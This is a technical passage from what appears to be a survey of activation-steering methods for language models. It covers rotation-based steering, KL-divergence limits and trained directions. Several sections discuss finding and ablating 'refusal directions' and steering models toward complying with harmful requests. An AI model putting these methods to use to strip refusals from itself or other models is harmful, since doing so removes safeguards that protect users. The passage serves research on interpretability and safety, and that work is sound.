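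A confidence gate sets t separately for each token. You and colleagues compare how well the activation matches u and its opposite, −u, and convert the two matches into probabilities. The difference between the probabilities reduces to one term,

δ = −tanh(kκ),

where k sets how sharply the result responds to the cosine κ. The value of δ is near 1 when the activation points away from the wanted behaviour and near −1 when it already points towards it. Steering begins only above a threshold τ:

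t = A(δ − τ)/(1 − τ) if δ > τ, and t = 0 otherwise.

The constant A caps the share of the angle that a token turns through. Suppose k = 5, τ = 0 and A = 0.5. A token with a cosine of −0.1 then has δ = 0.46 and t = 0.23, so it starts 95.7 degrees from u and turns by about 22 degrees. A token with a cosine of +0.1 is unchanged.

You et al. steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their direction was the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. They compared their method with several others, including Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the additive method described earlier that averages over many prompt pairs. "Choice" is the average of three multiple-choice scores. Judge models rated whether the open-ended answers were truthful and whether they were informative, and the last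 column is the product of the two rates.

| Model | Method | Choice | Truthful | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | 38.2 | 82.3 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| | CAA | 40.5 | 84.6 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| | Spherical | 53.2 | 82.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unsteered | 39.2 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 74.4 |
| | CAA | 43.2 | 99.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| | Spherical | 51.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 77.8 |

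The multiple-choice gains are large. You et al. treat the open answers as evidence that rotation preserves generation quality, although the two ratings, truthfulness and informativeness, don't measure fluency directly. In Qwen2.5-7B, addition made nearly every answer truthful but much less informative. Spherical Steering improved truthfulness less but kept the answers informative. In Llama-3.1-8B, Spherical Steering didn't improve truthfulness, and the whole gain came from more informative answers.

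You et al. attribute the better result to preserving length. But their method also differs from CAA in how far it turns each activation, and it leaves some tokens unchanged while CAA edits all of them. The confidence gate could explain much of the difference in informativeness, because it stops the method from steering tokens whose activations already point towards a truthful answer.

### Selective Steering

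Selective Steering borrows the plane from Angular Steering but rotates only at some layers. Dang and Ngo project the mean activations of the two prompt sets onto the chosen direction u at every layer k. They edit a layer only if the two projections have opposite signs:

(μ₊ᵏ·u)(μ₋ᵏ·u) < 0.

If the cheerful mean projects to 3 and the benign mean to −1, the product is −3, so the layer is edited. If they project to 5 and 2, the product is 10, so the layer is not edited, although the two means are almost as far apart. In Qwen2.5-7B, both means project near zero in the early layers and fall on opposite sides of zero in the middle layers. Dang and Ngo argue that rotating layers where the behaviour hasn't yet emerged only disturbs other features.

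At the selected layers, they rotate every activation by the same angle φ, using the first of the two rotation formulas above. They tested eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, again with refusal as the target behaviour. They measured coherence partly by the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. The figures for the three rotation methods are averages over the whole circle.

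| Model | Ablation | Angular | Adaptive Angular | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Selective Steering greatly reduced repetition in the Qwen and Gemma models, though not in Llama-3.1-8B. Benchmark scores improved similarly. On 100 school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-2B solved 70% unsteered, none with Angular Steering, 8% with the adaptive version and 69% with Selective Steering. Perplexity stayed below Dang and Ngo's threshold of 2.0 at every angle in all eight models. This includes Gemma-2-9B, whose repetition averaged 0.15, so text can evidently meet the threshold and still contain loops.

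Directional ablation had the lowest repetition in five of the eight models and the second lowest in the other three. It also kept Gemma-2-2B at 65% on the mathematics problems. Ablation shortens activations, so these results don't suggest that changing their length is enough to break the text. The comparison isn't quite fair to the rotations, because they include extreme angles, while ablation has a single setting.

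Vu and Nguyen reported coherent text from every model of 7 billion parameters or more under plain Angular Steering, whereas Dang and Ngo found near-total repetition in Gemma-2-9B. Neither paper explains the disagreement. In six of the eight models, Dang and Ngo's benchmark scores for additive steering are also identical to those for Angular Steering on all five tests. Two different edits would very rarely produce identical scores, so the additive scores are doubtful as a separate comparison.

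### A disputed proof about length

Dang and Ngo claim that Angular Steering fails because its practical formula, which turns activations to a fixed position θ, does not preserve their length. Their proof considers θ = 0, which they treat as the setting that should change nothing. They show that the formula usually changes the vector at this setting, and conclude that it changes the length.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula can change a vector without changing its length. With θ = 0, it turns (3, 4, 12) into (5, 0, 12), and both vectors have length 13. In general, the formula replaces the part of h inside the plane with another vector of the same length in the same plane, and leaves the perpendicular part alone. By Pythagoras' theorem, it therefore preserves the total length exactly, as does the other rotation formula.

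This changes the meaning of an experiment in which Dang and Ngo applied both formulas at the same selected layers and with the same angle. Only their own formula changed the target behaviour much. The experiment compares turning each activation by an angle with turning all activations to one position, although they present it as a test of length preservation. For example, an activation at 120 degrees in the plane ends up at 320 degrees if it turns by 200 degrees, but at 200 degrees if it turns to position 200. Dang and Ngo had also chosen the angle that worked best for their own formula, which put the other one at a disadvantage.

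In a second, more informative experiment, Dang and Ngo kept their rotation formula fixed and varied the layers, comparing the layers they had selected with early layers, late layers, a random half and all layers. Rotating at all layers produced incoherent or repetitive text in the smaller models, even though the formula preserved activation length at every layer. The choice of layers therefore affects the output even when length is preserved, and it probably explains much of the improvement over Angular Steering.

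### Separating turning from rescaling

Aparin and Gaintseva designed their study to separate the two effects. They write an activation in terms of its length r, its cosine c with the steering direction u, and a unit vector v for the remainder:

h = r(c·u + √(1 − c²)·v).

Steering can change c, r or both. The six edits that were compared differ in whether they keep r and whether they give every token the same cosine γ. In the table, a is a strength, ψ′ is the angle to u after turning by a fixed amount, and b is a length factor.

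| Edit | Result | Keeps length | Same final cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + a·u | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | r(h + a·u)/‖h + a·u‖ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + a·u, with a different a for each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a cosine | r(γ·u + √(1 − γ²)·v) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by an angle | r(cos ψ′·u + sin ψ′·v) | Yes | No |
| Scaled rotation | b·r(γ·u + √(1 − γ²)·v) | No | Yes |

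The fourth edit is called Spherical Steering, but it has no confidence gate, and it rotates every token's activation to the same cosine instead of rotating each one by a fraction of its angle.

Matched addition solves for the strength that brings each token to the target:

a = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c).

The rotation gives the same direction as the fourth edit, matched addition, but a different length. For an activation of length 10 at right angles to u and a target of γ = 0.7, matched addition uses a = 9.8 and gives a vector of length 14, while the rotation keeps the length at 10. The two vectors would produce identical tokens at the last layer, so any difference between their effects at an earlier layer must come from length.

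Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They edited the residual stream at one layer, 75% of the way through each model, and steered for truthfulness, sentiment and low toxicity on four datasets. To measure damage, they had the steered model predict 200 Wikipedia passages and divided its perplexity by the unsteered model's. The scored text is always ordinary prose, so repetitive output from the steered model can't produce a deceptively low perplexity. They also checked for damage with 300 MMLU questions.

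The next table gives the perplexity ratios for scaled rotation. A length factor of 1.0 keeps the activation's length unchanged. The last column gives the average gain on the steering tasks at that factor, in percentage points.

| Target cosine | Factor 0.9 | Factor 1.0 | Factor 1.1 | Factor 1.2 | Task gain at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
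| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 |

At the strongest setting, lengthening the activations by 20% cut perplexity from 152 times the unsteered level to 84 times, and it gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 runs. It had little effect on the tasks, where the best and worst length factors differed by at most 2.5 points. So keeping the original length was not the best choice there, and length affects damage separately from the steering.

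This improvement still leaves the model useless. A perplexity ratio of 152 amounts to about 5 nats of extra surprisal per token, and a ratio of 84 to about 4.4. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the ratio fell from 453 to 282. A cosine of around 0.3 is the setting worth using, because it achieves most of the task gain with a perplexity ratio of 1.7. At that setting, the choice of length factor hardly matters. The data don't show which factor is best for strong steering, because 1.2 was the largest that Aparin and Gaintseva tried.

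They suggest that an activation's length limits how much information it can hold. If an activation of length 10 starts at a right angle to the steering direction, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 with that direction shrinks the part that represents everything else from 10 to 7.1. Multiplying the activation by 1.2 brings that part back up to 8.6. This can't be the full explanation, because the factor lengthens the steered part in the same proportion and the next module normalises both. Length can only matter by changing how much later modules' outputs weigh against the activation they are added to. Perhaps strong steering gives later modules such an unnatural input that their outputs do harm, and a longer activation dilutes them. Nobody has tested either idea.

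### Was length the cause?

If additive steering does its damage by changing the length of activations, rescaled addition should repair most of that damage, because it restores each activation's length. Aparin and Gaintseva compared addition with and without rescaling, adjusting the strength so that both reached the same average cosine, and found that the two performed very similarly on the steering tasks and on perplexity.

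This is hard to reconcile with the clear effect of length in the previous experiment. The first token of each passage may explain the difference, because its activation is very long in Llama and Qwen models. An edit of fixed strength barely turns that activation, whereas rotation to a fixed cosine turns it as far as any other token's. If turning it causes much of the damage, its length may matter only for edits that turn it. An easy test would be to leave the first token unedited.

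Comparing two edits that both preserve length gives even stronger evidence against the usual explanation. Rescaled addition and rotation by a fixed angle can have the same average cosine but turn individual activations by different amounts. For example, suppose two activations are at right angles to u, with lengths 5 and 20. Adding 10 units turns the short one by 63 degrees and the long one by 27, while a fixed rotation turns both by 45. At high strengths, the fixed rotation had much higher perplexity than rescaled addition. Preserving length is therefore not enough for stable text, and how far each token's activation turns matters a great deal.

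Turning the part of an activation perpendicular to u also raises perplexity. In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva turned only this part, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and kept the activation's length and its cosine with u fixed. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23% on average, and by 32% to 43% when they turned it towards the directions in which activations vary most. Angular Steering causes this kind of damage by shifting activations along its second axis, while rotating along the shortest arc avoids it.

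All six edits used the same kind of difference-of-means direction, at one layer in each model. The results are good evidence about how to apply a direction at that depth, but they can't show whether the best length depends on the quality of the direction.

### Length and overlap

Preserving length does not correct for a direction that overlaps the benign mean. In the cheerful example, raw ablation moved the benign mean from (10, 0) to (6.4, −4.8), which has length 8. Stretching it back to length 10 gives (8, −6), which still points 37 degrees away from the original.

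At the last layer, the stretched and unstretched activations give exactly the same logits. Restoring the length after the raw ablation in Gemma-2-9B would therefore have left every looping answer unchanged, so the change in length cannot have caused the looping.

Overlap also causes errors in the rules that decide when to rotate. The confidence gate in Spherical Steering treats a cosine of zero as neutral. If ordinary text has an average cosine of −0.28 with the direction, as it did at the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B, then k = 5 gives δ = 0.89 on a typical ordinary token, and the gate would apply almost the strongest possible rotation. With Gemma-2-9B's average of 0.44, δ is −0.98, and the gate would stay shut on text that needs steering. With the same average, the adaptive mask in Angular Steering would do the opposite and rotate most ordinary text.

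Applied to the same last-layer averages, the layer rule in Selective Steering would skip Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary and target prompts both have positive gates (0.44 and 0.68). It would still accept Llama-3.2-3B, where the gates are −0.28 and 0.32, despite an overlap of 0.44. The rule also doesn't work with a mean-out direction. Projecting out a layer's benign mean makes the benign projection zero, so the product of the two projections is zero and the layer never qualifies. A rule for mean-out directions would have to use the size of the target projection instead.

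Correcting the direction removes most of the change in length that ablation causes on ordinary text. Full ablation shortens an activation by 10% at a gate of 0.44, but by only about 0.1% at a gate of 0.05. On target prompts the gate stays large, so a mean-out ablation at an earlier layer still shortens those activations noticeably. Multiplying each ablated activation by ‖h‖/‖h′‖ restores its length without changing its direction, but the results for rescaled addition give little reason to expect much benefit.

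## Selecting and training directions under a KL limit

Projecting out the benign mean and preserving length each correct a suspected cause of damage, but neither measures how much the model's output still changes. To limit that change, a researcher can compute many candidate directions and discard those whose KL divergence on benign prompts is too high, or train a new direction with the KL divergence as part of the loss.

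### Filtering candidates

A pair of prompt sets gives a different raw direction at every layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues computed one candidate direction per layer for each token that the chat template inserts after the user's request. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates.

They scored the candidates on 32 target prompts and 32 ordinary prompts that had played no part in the means. They discarded a candidate if

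- ablating it gave an average KL divergence of 0.1 nats or more on the ordinary prompts,
- adding it to ordinary prompts did not produce the behaviour, or
- it came from the last fifth of the layers.

From the rest they chose the candidate whose ablation had the largest effect on the target prompts.

The layer condition excludes directions that work only by blocking particular words. Near the end of the network, a "cheerfulness" direction might suppress the word "Great" without changing the tone. Dang and Ngo's last-layer edits would fail this condition.

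All the scores come from the first token of the answer, so the procedure generates no text. It took about an hour for the largest models, which have 72 billion parameters.

### What a limit of 0.1 nats allows

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a KL limit into a statement about probabilities. The total variation between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other:

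TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| ≤ √(KL/2).

At 0.1 nats, the bound is √0.05 ≈ 0.22, so an edit that passes moves at most about 22% of the probability mass in the first-token distribution, averaged over the validation prompts. The inequality holds whichever distribution comes first in the KL.

The average can still be under the limit when the output collapses on one prompt. In the film example, the edit that put a probability of 0.99 on "long" had a KL divergence of 3.19 nats. If one prompt in 32 had that divergence and the other 31 didn't change, the average would be 0.0996, and the candidate would pass.

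First-token KL also doesn't cover the rest of the answer. Arditi and colleagues measured the effect on whole answers by having each original model answer 100 ordinary instructions, then calculating how much ablating the chosen direction raised the cross-entropy loss on those answers. The table compares this rise with the filter's KL score and with changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

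| Model | First-token KL | Rise in loss per token | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 0.014 | 0.006 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.034 | 0.015 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Yi 6B | 0.046 | 0.034 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.067 | 0.057 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.069 | 0.036 | −2.0 | −6.3 |
| Yi 34B | 0.069 | 0.068 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.077 | 0.009 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

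The losses are small, so the filter basically worked. But among directions that passed, the KL score only weakly predicted damage, with a rank correlation of about 0.27 with the rise in loss across these eight models. Yi 34B had a slightly lower KL score than Qwen 1.8B, yet its loss rose more than seven times as much. Qwen 7B was the only one of the eight to do clearly worse on mathematics, but its KL score was unremarkable.

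The limit also applies only to ablation, although people use the same directions for additive steering. On ordinary web text, ablation changed Gemma 2B's loss from 3.51 to 3.49, while addition raised it to 3.74. Anyone who plans to add a direction should compute the KL with the direction added, at the strength they intend to use. (For a behaviour like refusal this is awkward, because addition is supposed to change the answers to ordinary prompts.)

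Another weakness of choosing the largest effect is that the ranking ignores KL once a candidate has passed the limit. A candidate just under the limit therefore ranks above one with much lower KL and a slightly smaller effect. The average KL over 32 prompts is also noisy, so some candidates will pass only because their KL happens to be low on those prompts.

### Training with a KL penalty

A training loss weighs effect against damage instead of imposing a cut-off. In its general form it is

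L(u) = L_effect(u) + λ · KL_benign(u),

where L_effect is low when the edit produces the wanted behaviour, and λ sets the price of disturbing benign text. Gradient descent then adjusts the entries of u to lower the total.

Choosing among three existing directions is enough to show how a KL limit differs from a KL penalty. Suppose three cheerfulness directions have the following effects and KL divergences (the numbers are invented).

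| Candidate | Effect | KL | Effect − 1 × KL | Effect − 10 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 0.35 | 7.65 | 4.5 |
| B | 6.0 | 0.09 | 5.91 | 5.1 |
| C | 5.5 | 0.01 | 5.49 | 5.4 |

A filter at 0.1 nats rejects A and selects B. A penalty with λ = 10 selects C, which has almost the same effect as B with a ninth of the KL, and a penalty with λ = 1 selects A. A penalty can therefore find a better trade-off between effect and KL than a filter, but it doesn't guarantee any particular KL, and someone has to choose λ.

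Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained refusal directions with a loss of this kind:

L = λ_abl · L_abl + λ_add · L_add + λ_ret · L_ret.

If the behaviour were cheerfulness, L_abl would be low when ablating the direction made a normally cheerful answer neutral, and L_add would be low when adding the direction made a normally neutral answer cheerful. The last part, the retain term, is the KL divergence between the ablated and original models on benign prompts. The search starts with a random vector and rescales it to length one after every step. The model's weights never change.

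The retain term covers more of the answer than the filter does. For each benign prompt, the original model generates 29 tokens, and the loss compares the original and modified models over 30 positions, starting with the last token of the chat template. Both models get the original's text as input, so the term still can't detect loops that would appear when the modified model generates its own text.

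Wollschläger and colleagues compared the trained direction with a raw direction that Arditi and colleagues' procedure chose. Both came from the same layer of each model, so a better layer can't explain the difference in results. The largest side effects were on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The table shows how many points each model lost after ablation.

| Model | Filtered raw direction | Trained direction |
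|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.5 | 2.9 |

Training reduced the loss in every model, by 40% on average. But TruthfulQA is an imperfect measure of damage because it includes questions on stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where a change in refusal legitimately changes the answer. The smaller loss could also occur because the trained directions have a weaker effect, but this is probably not the main explanation, since Wollschläger and colleagues report that their directions were competitive with the raw ones on the target behaviour.

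The retain term may work partly like the mean-out projection, by reducing the direction's overlap with the benign mean. This overlap raises the KL, so gradient descent should tend to reduce it. One could easily check whether trained directions overlap less with the benign mean than raw ones do, and whether projecting out the benign mean alone gives the same improvement on TruthfulQA.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in which every direction controls refusal, so training with a retain term can favor the directions with fewer side effects.

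### A limit on each token

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) also uses gradient descent, but it steers values such as honesty and limits the damage with total variation instead of KL. It trains small rotations of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, so that a setting of +1 shifts the model towards honesty and −1 shifts it away. The training data are 800 pairs of template sentences that differ in whether they describe the model as honest or dishonest.

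The permitted change depends on how uncertain the original model was. If H is the entropy of the original distribution at a token, the limit for that token is

θ = 0.3 · √(H + 0.1).

If the total variation stays within θ, the penalty is zero. Beyond it, the penalty is

φ = −λ · ln(1 − (TV − θ)/(1 − θ)),

which grows without bound as the total variation approaches one.

For "The film was", with next-token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 and the limit is 0.23. Moving the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a total variation of 0.1 and no penalty. Moving them to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a total variation of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.09λ. The collapsed version has a penalty of 1.30λ. If the original model was certain of the next token, the limit falls to 0.095. The limit is therefore tighter for punctuation and the later parts of long words, where only one continuation makes sense, and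 looser where several words would fit.

Clark also avoids a plain average over tokens. The combined penalty is

τ · ln(mean of exp(φ/τ)),

where a small τ gives the worst tokens more weight. Suppose that one token in 30 has a penalty of 3 and the others have none. The plain average is 0.1, but with τ = 0.5 this formula gives 1.33. The same formula, applied to prompts, would make it much harder for a filter to overlook a collapse on one prompt in 32.

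Clark prefers total variation because KL only slightly penalizes moving probability onto rare tokens, and many such moves can add up. This is true of KL with the original model first, but total variation doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example of an edit that adds a stray token, the total variation is 0.1 and Clark's limit at that token is 0.25, so the edit incurs no penalty, even if it happens at every such position. For the same edit, KL with the edited model first is 1.06 nats, far above any usual limit. Combining Clark's per-token limit with that order of KL would catch more than either does alone.

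Clark argues that the constraint doesn't distort the result, since it has no gradient once training has converged. That holds only if the best solution lies inside the limit. If a stronger edit would still improve the main loss, training ends at the limit, and the result depends on where the limit is set.

On 1,360 moral dilemmas unlike the training sentences, the trained Gemma-3-1B scored 6.9 times as high as simple prompting on a measure that rewards intended changes of answer and penalises unintended ones. A difference-of-means vector had no useful effect. Results varied considerably between random starting points, and larger models needed extra tuning. These scores compare complete methods, so they don't show whether total variation works better than KL.

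### Selecting by activations

Output-based scores require a list of words that indicate the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues listed the typical first tokens of a refusal for each model family. Such a list is hard to write for tone. It can also mislead, because an answer that begins with "I" may refuse the request or agree to it.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, rank candidates by their effect on activations instead. They first find the 10% of layers at which target and ordinary prompts have the least similar activations. At those layers they compute two cosines:

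score = cos(ordinary prompts with the direction added, target prompts) + cos(target prompts with the direction ablated, ordinary prompts).

Each term compares mean activations on two prompt sets, and the activations on the second set are unedited. Adding the best direction makes activations on ordinary prompts most similar to those on target prompts, and ablating it makes activations on target prompts most similar to those on ordinary prompts.

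The score can penalise overlap with the benign mean. In the cheerful example, raw ablation moves the cheerful mean from (13, 4) to (6.4, −4.8). Its cosine with the benign mean (10, 0) falls from 0.96 to 0.80, so the edit makes the two less alike. Mean-out ablation moves it to (13, 0), which has a cosine of 1. (COSMIC measures similarity at layers that may lie well after the edit, where the arithmetic is no longer this simple.)

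But neither term includes ordinary prompts with the direction ablated, and a careless edit does its damage on those prompts. Siu and colleagues describe COSMIC as entirely independent of model outputs, yet their appendix adds the KL limit of 0.1 and the layer condition from Arditi and colleagues. COSMIC therefore replaces the ranking of directions by effect but still uses model outputs to filter them.

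The ranking is most useful when outputs don't show which candidates are good. In one test, an instruction before every validation prompt made the model give the same refusal each time, so word counts could not separate good candidates from bad ones. COSMIC still chose the same layer and token position as without the instruction in 10 of 12 cases. When the instruction also preceded the prompts used to compute the directions, steering became much weaker in several models, because the candidates themselves didn't contain the distinction that the ranking was meant to find.

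In ordinary conditions, the directions COSMIC chose steered about as well as those chosen by output-based methods in most of the models, and reasoning tests showed no significant difference in side effects. But selecting by similarity alone can fail, as it did in Gemma-2-27B, where COSMIC chose a direction from the first layer and ablating it had no effect on the target behaviour.

### The same limit across methods and models

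Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested how much a KL filter helps beyond refusal. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for three kinds of behaviour: compliance with harmful requests, hallucination and social bias. They compared five methods:

- directional ablation at all layers,
- ablation with the affine offset at one layer,
- Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA),
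- adding the first principal component of the activations (PCA), and
- adding principal components of differences between randomly paired activations, at several layers (LAT).

For each method, they searched every second layer in the middle of the network and, for the additive methods, whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. They discarded settings with a first-token KL above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. From the rest, they kept the setting that worked best on validation data.

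They measured side effects as the root mean square change in the scores on all benchmarks outside the target behaviour:

entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − original score)²).

If one benchmark rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, the average change is −1, but the entanglement is 7.1. Squared changes don't cancel out, so random variation in the scores also increases the entanglement.

Removing the KL filter often more than doubled the average entanglement across the five methods, but steering for hallucination and harmful compliance was at least as effective without the filter. This comparison is the most direct evidence that the filter is worth having, because nothing else changed. The filter uses only the first token on ordinary instructions, yet it also reduced side effects on benchmarks that have little in common with those instructions.

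Even with the filter, the largest remaining changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and in moral and political judgements. These changes exceeded 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B, while reasoning scores moved by less than 2 points in every model, so a researcher who checked only reasoning would have missed them.

The researchers also tried conditional steering without a KL filter. This method steers the model only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a stored vector for the target behaviour. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than unconditional steering with or without the filter, and its side effects were only slightly larger than those of filtered steering. It did poorly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the similarity check did not separate them well.

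The next table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement, with the KL filter in place.

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| Offset | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 |
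| LAT | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |

No method is best for every model and behavior. LAT has the best ratio for bias in Gemma and Qwen but the worst in Llama. PCA is best for hallucination in Llama but second worst in Gemma. Side effects also differ by model. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

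A negative ratio means that steering made the target behaviour worse, because entanglement can't be negative. Siu and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign that side effects outweigh the improvement. High ratios also need care, because they can come from a small improvement divided by very small side effects, as LAT's do for bias.

Part of the variation between models may come from the search. The researchers scaled every direction to length one, so the additive methods could move an activation by at most 3 units per edited layer. A 3-unit change is a weaker edit in models whose activations have larger norms.

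### Flawed candidates and overfitting

Filtering can't improve a direction. If every candidate overlaps with the benign mean, the filter returns the least bad one. Wollschläger and colleagues report that in many models, especially the Qwen2.5 family, most raw candidates had side effects too large to use. One good candidate is enough, and Arditi and colleagues found one in each of their 13 models. But when few candidates pass, the researcher has to accept whichever layer and effect they have, and in some models none pass.

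The objection applies more to raw candidates than to filtering. A researcher can project the benign mean out of every candidate before computing any KL, which should let more candidates pass where overlap is the problem. *STEERINGSAFETY* comes closest to testing this, since it applies the same filter to raw ablation and to the affine offset. The offset had a better ratio in some cases and a worse one in others, but it edited only one layer while raw ablation edited all of them, so the comparison is weak evidence about the correction.

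A filter can only pick one of perhaps 160 fixed vectors, none of which depends on the KL scores. Training removes that limit, but gradient descent can fit the direction's thousands of free entries to the particular benign prompts in the retain term. For ablation at one layer, any direction perpendicular to every benign activation in the training set has a KL of exactly zero on that set. If the set contains 3,000 activations, from 30 positions in each of 100 prompts, and the model has 3,600 dimensions, such directions form a subspace of at least 600 dimensions. Ablating one of them could still change the output on a new prompt.

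The TruthfulQA results suggest that the trained directions did not overfit much to their benign training prompts. Those prompts came from Alpaca instructions, which differ from TruthfulQA questions, so a direction that protected only its training prompts would probably not have beaten the filtered one in all seven models. Filtering can also overfit. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, the settings that produced negative ratios were the best available on validation data but made the behaviour worse on the test data.

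Gradient descent can also cause side effects that the penalty doesn't measure. A retain term computed on the original model's text doesn't penalize loops in the steered model's own output, and if it is computed at only one strength, the model may behave differently at others. Hewitt also trained his vectors with a KL term, and they produced unrelated behaviours when he changed their length. A trained direction therefore needs testing on full answers, on benign prompts from another source and at every strength intended for use.

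Filtering mean-out candidates is the sensible first step because it takes little compute and carries little risk of overfitting. Training a direction requires more tests, but it is worthwhile when no candidate passes or when those that pass have too little effect. A fair comparison of the two methods would use the same layers, match their effect on the target behaviour, and measure the sequence KL on benign prompts that neither method had used.

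## Setting the size and metric of an edit from KL divergence

A filter measures the KL divergence after someone has picked a direction and a strength. For small edits, a researcher can predict the KL in advance with a short calculation and solve for the strength that just meets a limit. The researcher can also use this calculation to choose the direction.

### The quadratic approximation

Suppose an edit adds γv to an activation, where v is a direction and γ the strength. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each token's score responds to each entry of the activation. For a small γ, the scores change by about γd, where d = Jv has one number per token. The softmax then turns the original probabilities P into

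Q(x) = P(x)·exp(γd(x)) / Σ P(y)·exp(γd(y)).

Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(P‖Q) = ln(Σ P(x)·exp(γd(x))) − γ Σ P(x)·d(x).

Expanded in powers of γ, the logarithm is γ times the mean of d, plus ½γ² times its variance, plus higher-order terms. The mean cancels, which leaves

KL ≈ ½γ²q, where q = vᵀJᵀFJv.

F is the Fisher information of the output distribution, the matrix diag(P) − PPᵀ, and q is the variance of d under the original model's probabilities. Raising every score by the same amount therefore gives a q of zero, and changing the scores of tokens that the model would almost never choose adds very little to q.

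Setting the KL equal to a limit ε and solving for the strength gives

γ = √(2ε/q).

With ε = 0.1, the allowed strength γ is 2 for a direction with q = 0.05 and 0.5 for one with q = 0.8. The second direction produces 16 times as much KL divergence per unit of squared strength, so its allowed strength is a quarter as large.

We can find q without building J. We run the remaining layers on h + ηv and h − ηv for a tiny η, subtract the second set of scores from the first, divide by 2η and take the variance.

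The value of q differs between tokens as well as between directions. If two benign tokens have q = 0.05 and q = 0.8, and their average KL is limited to 0.1 nats, the maximum shared strength is √(0.2/0.425) ≈ 0.69. At that strength, the token with q = 0.8 has a KL of 0.19 nats and the other has 0.01. Applying the same limit to each token would lower the maximum strength to 0.5.

Directional ablation moves the activation by s(h·u), so the KL is about ½s²(h·u)²q. In the cheerful example, the benign mean has a component of 6 along the raw direction. If q = 0.05, keeping the KL under 0.1 nats limits the move to 2 units, so s can be at most a third of full strength. The benign mean has no component along the mean-out direction, so the formula doesn't limit s in that case.

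### When the approximation fails

The higher-order terms matter most where the model is nearly certain. In the earlier example, suppose "The film was" continues with "good" at probability 0.8 and "long" at 0.2, and the edit raises the score of "long" by 1 per unit of strength. Then q is 0.16, and the second-order approximation allows γ = 1.12 for a limit of 0.1 nats. The true KL at that strength is 0.12 nats, or 0.08 if the edit raises the score of "good" instead, and both values are close enough to the limit for most purposes.

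If the original probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the variance q falls to 0.0099 and the formula allows γ = 4.5. The true KL is then 0.59 nats, almost six times the limit. The variance was small only because "long" was so unlikely, and a large edit makes it likely. The next token is also nearly certain in stock openings and the later parts of long words, so a strength computed there will often be too high.

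The approximation is also the same for KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P), because they have the same quadratic term. It therefore doesn't distinguish an edit that adds stray tokens from one that drops normal options, although the exact values of the two divergences differ greatly when an edit is large.

J changes as the activation moves, so a tiny q shows only that a small first step has little effect on the output. For example, if v points along the activation h at the last layer, lengthening h changes nothing after normalisation, so q is zero and the formula allows any strength. But subtracting 2h from h gives −h, which reverses the sign of every score.

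The formula covers only one edit at one token. During generation, each new token also attends to earlier activations that the edit has changed, and q doesn't include their effect.

### Shorter chains of thought

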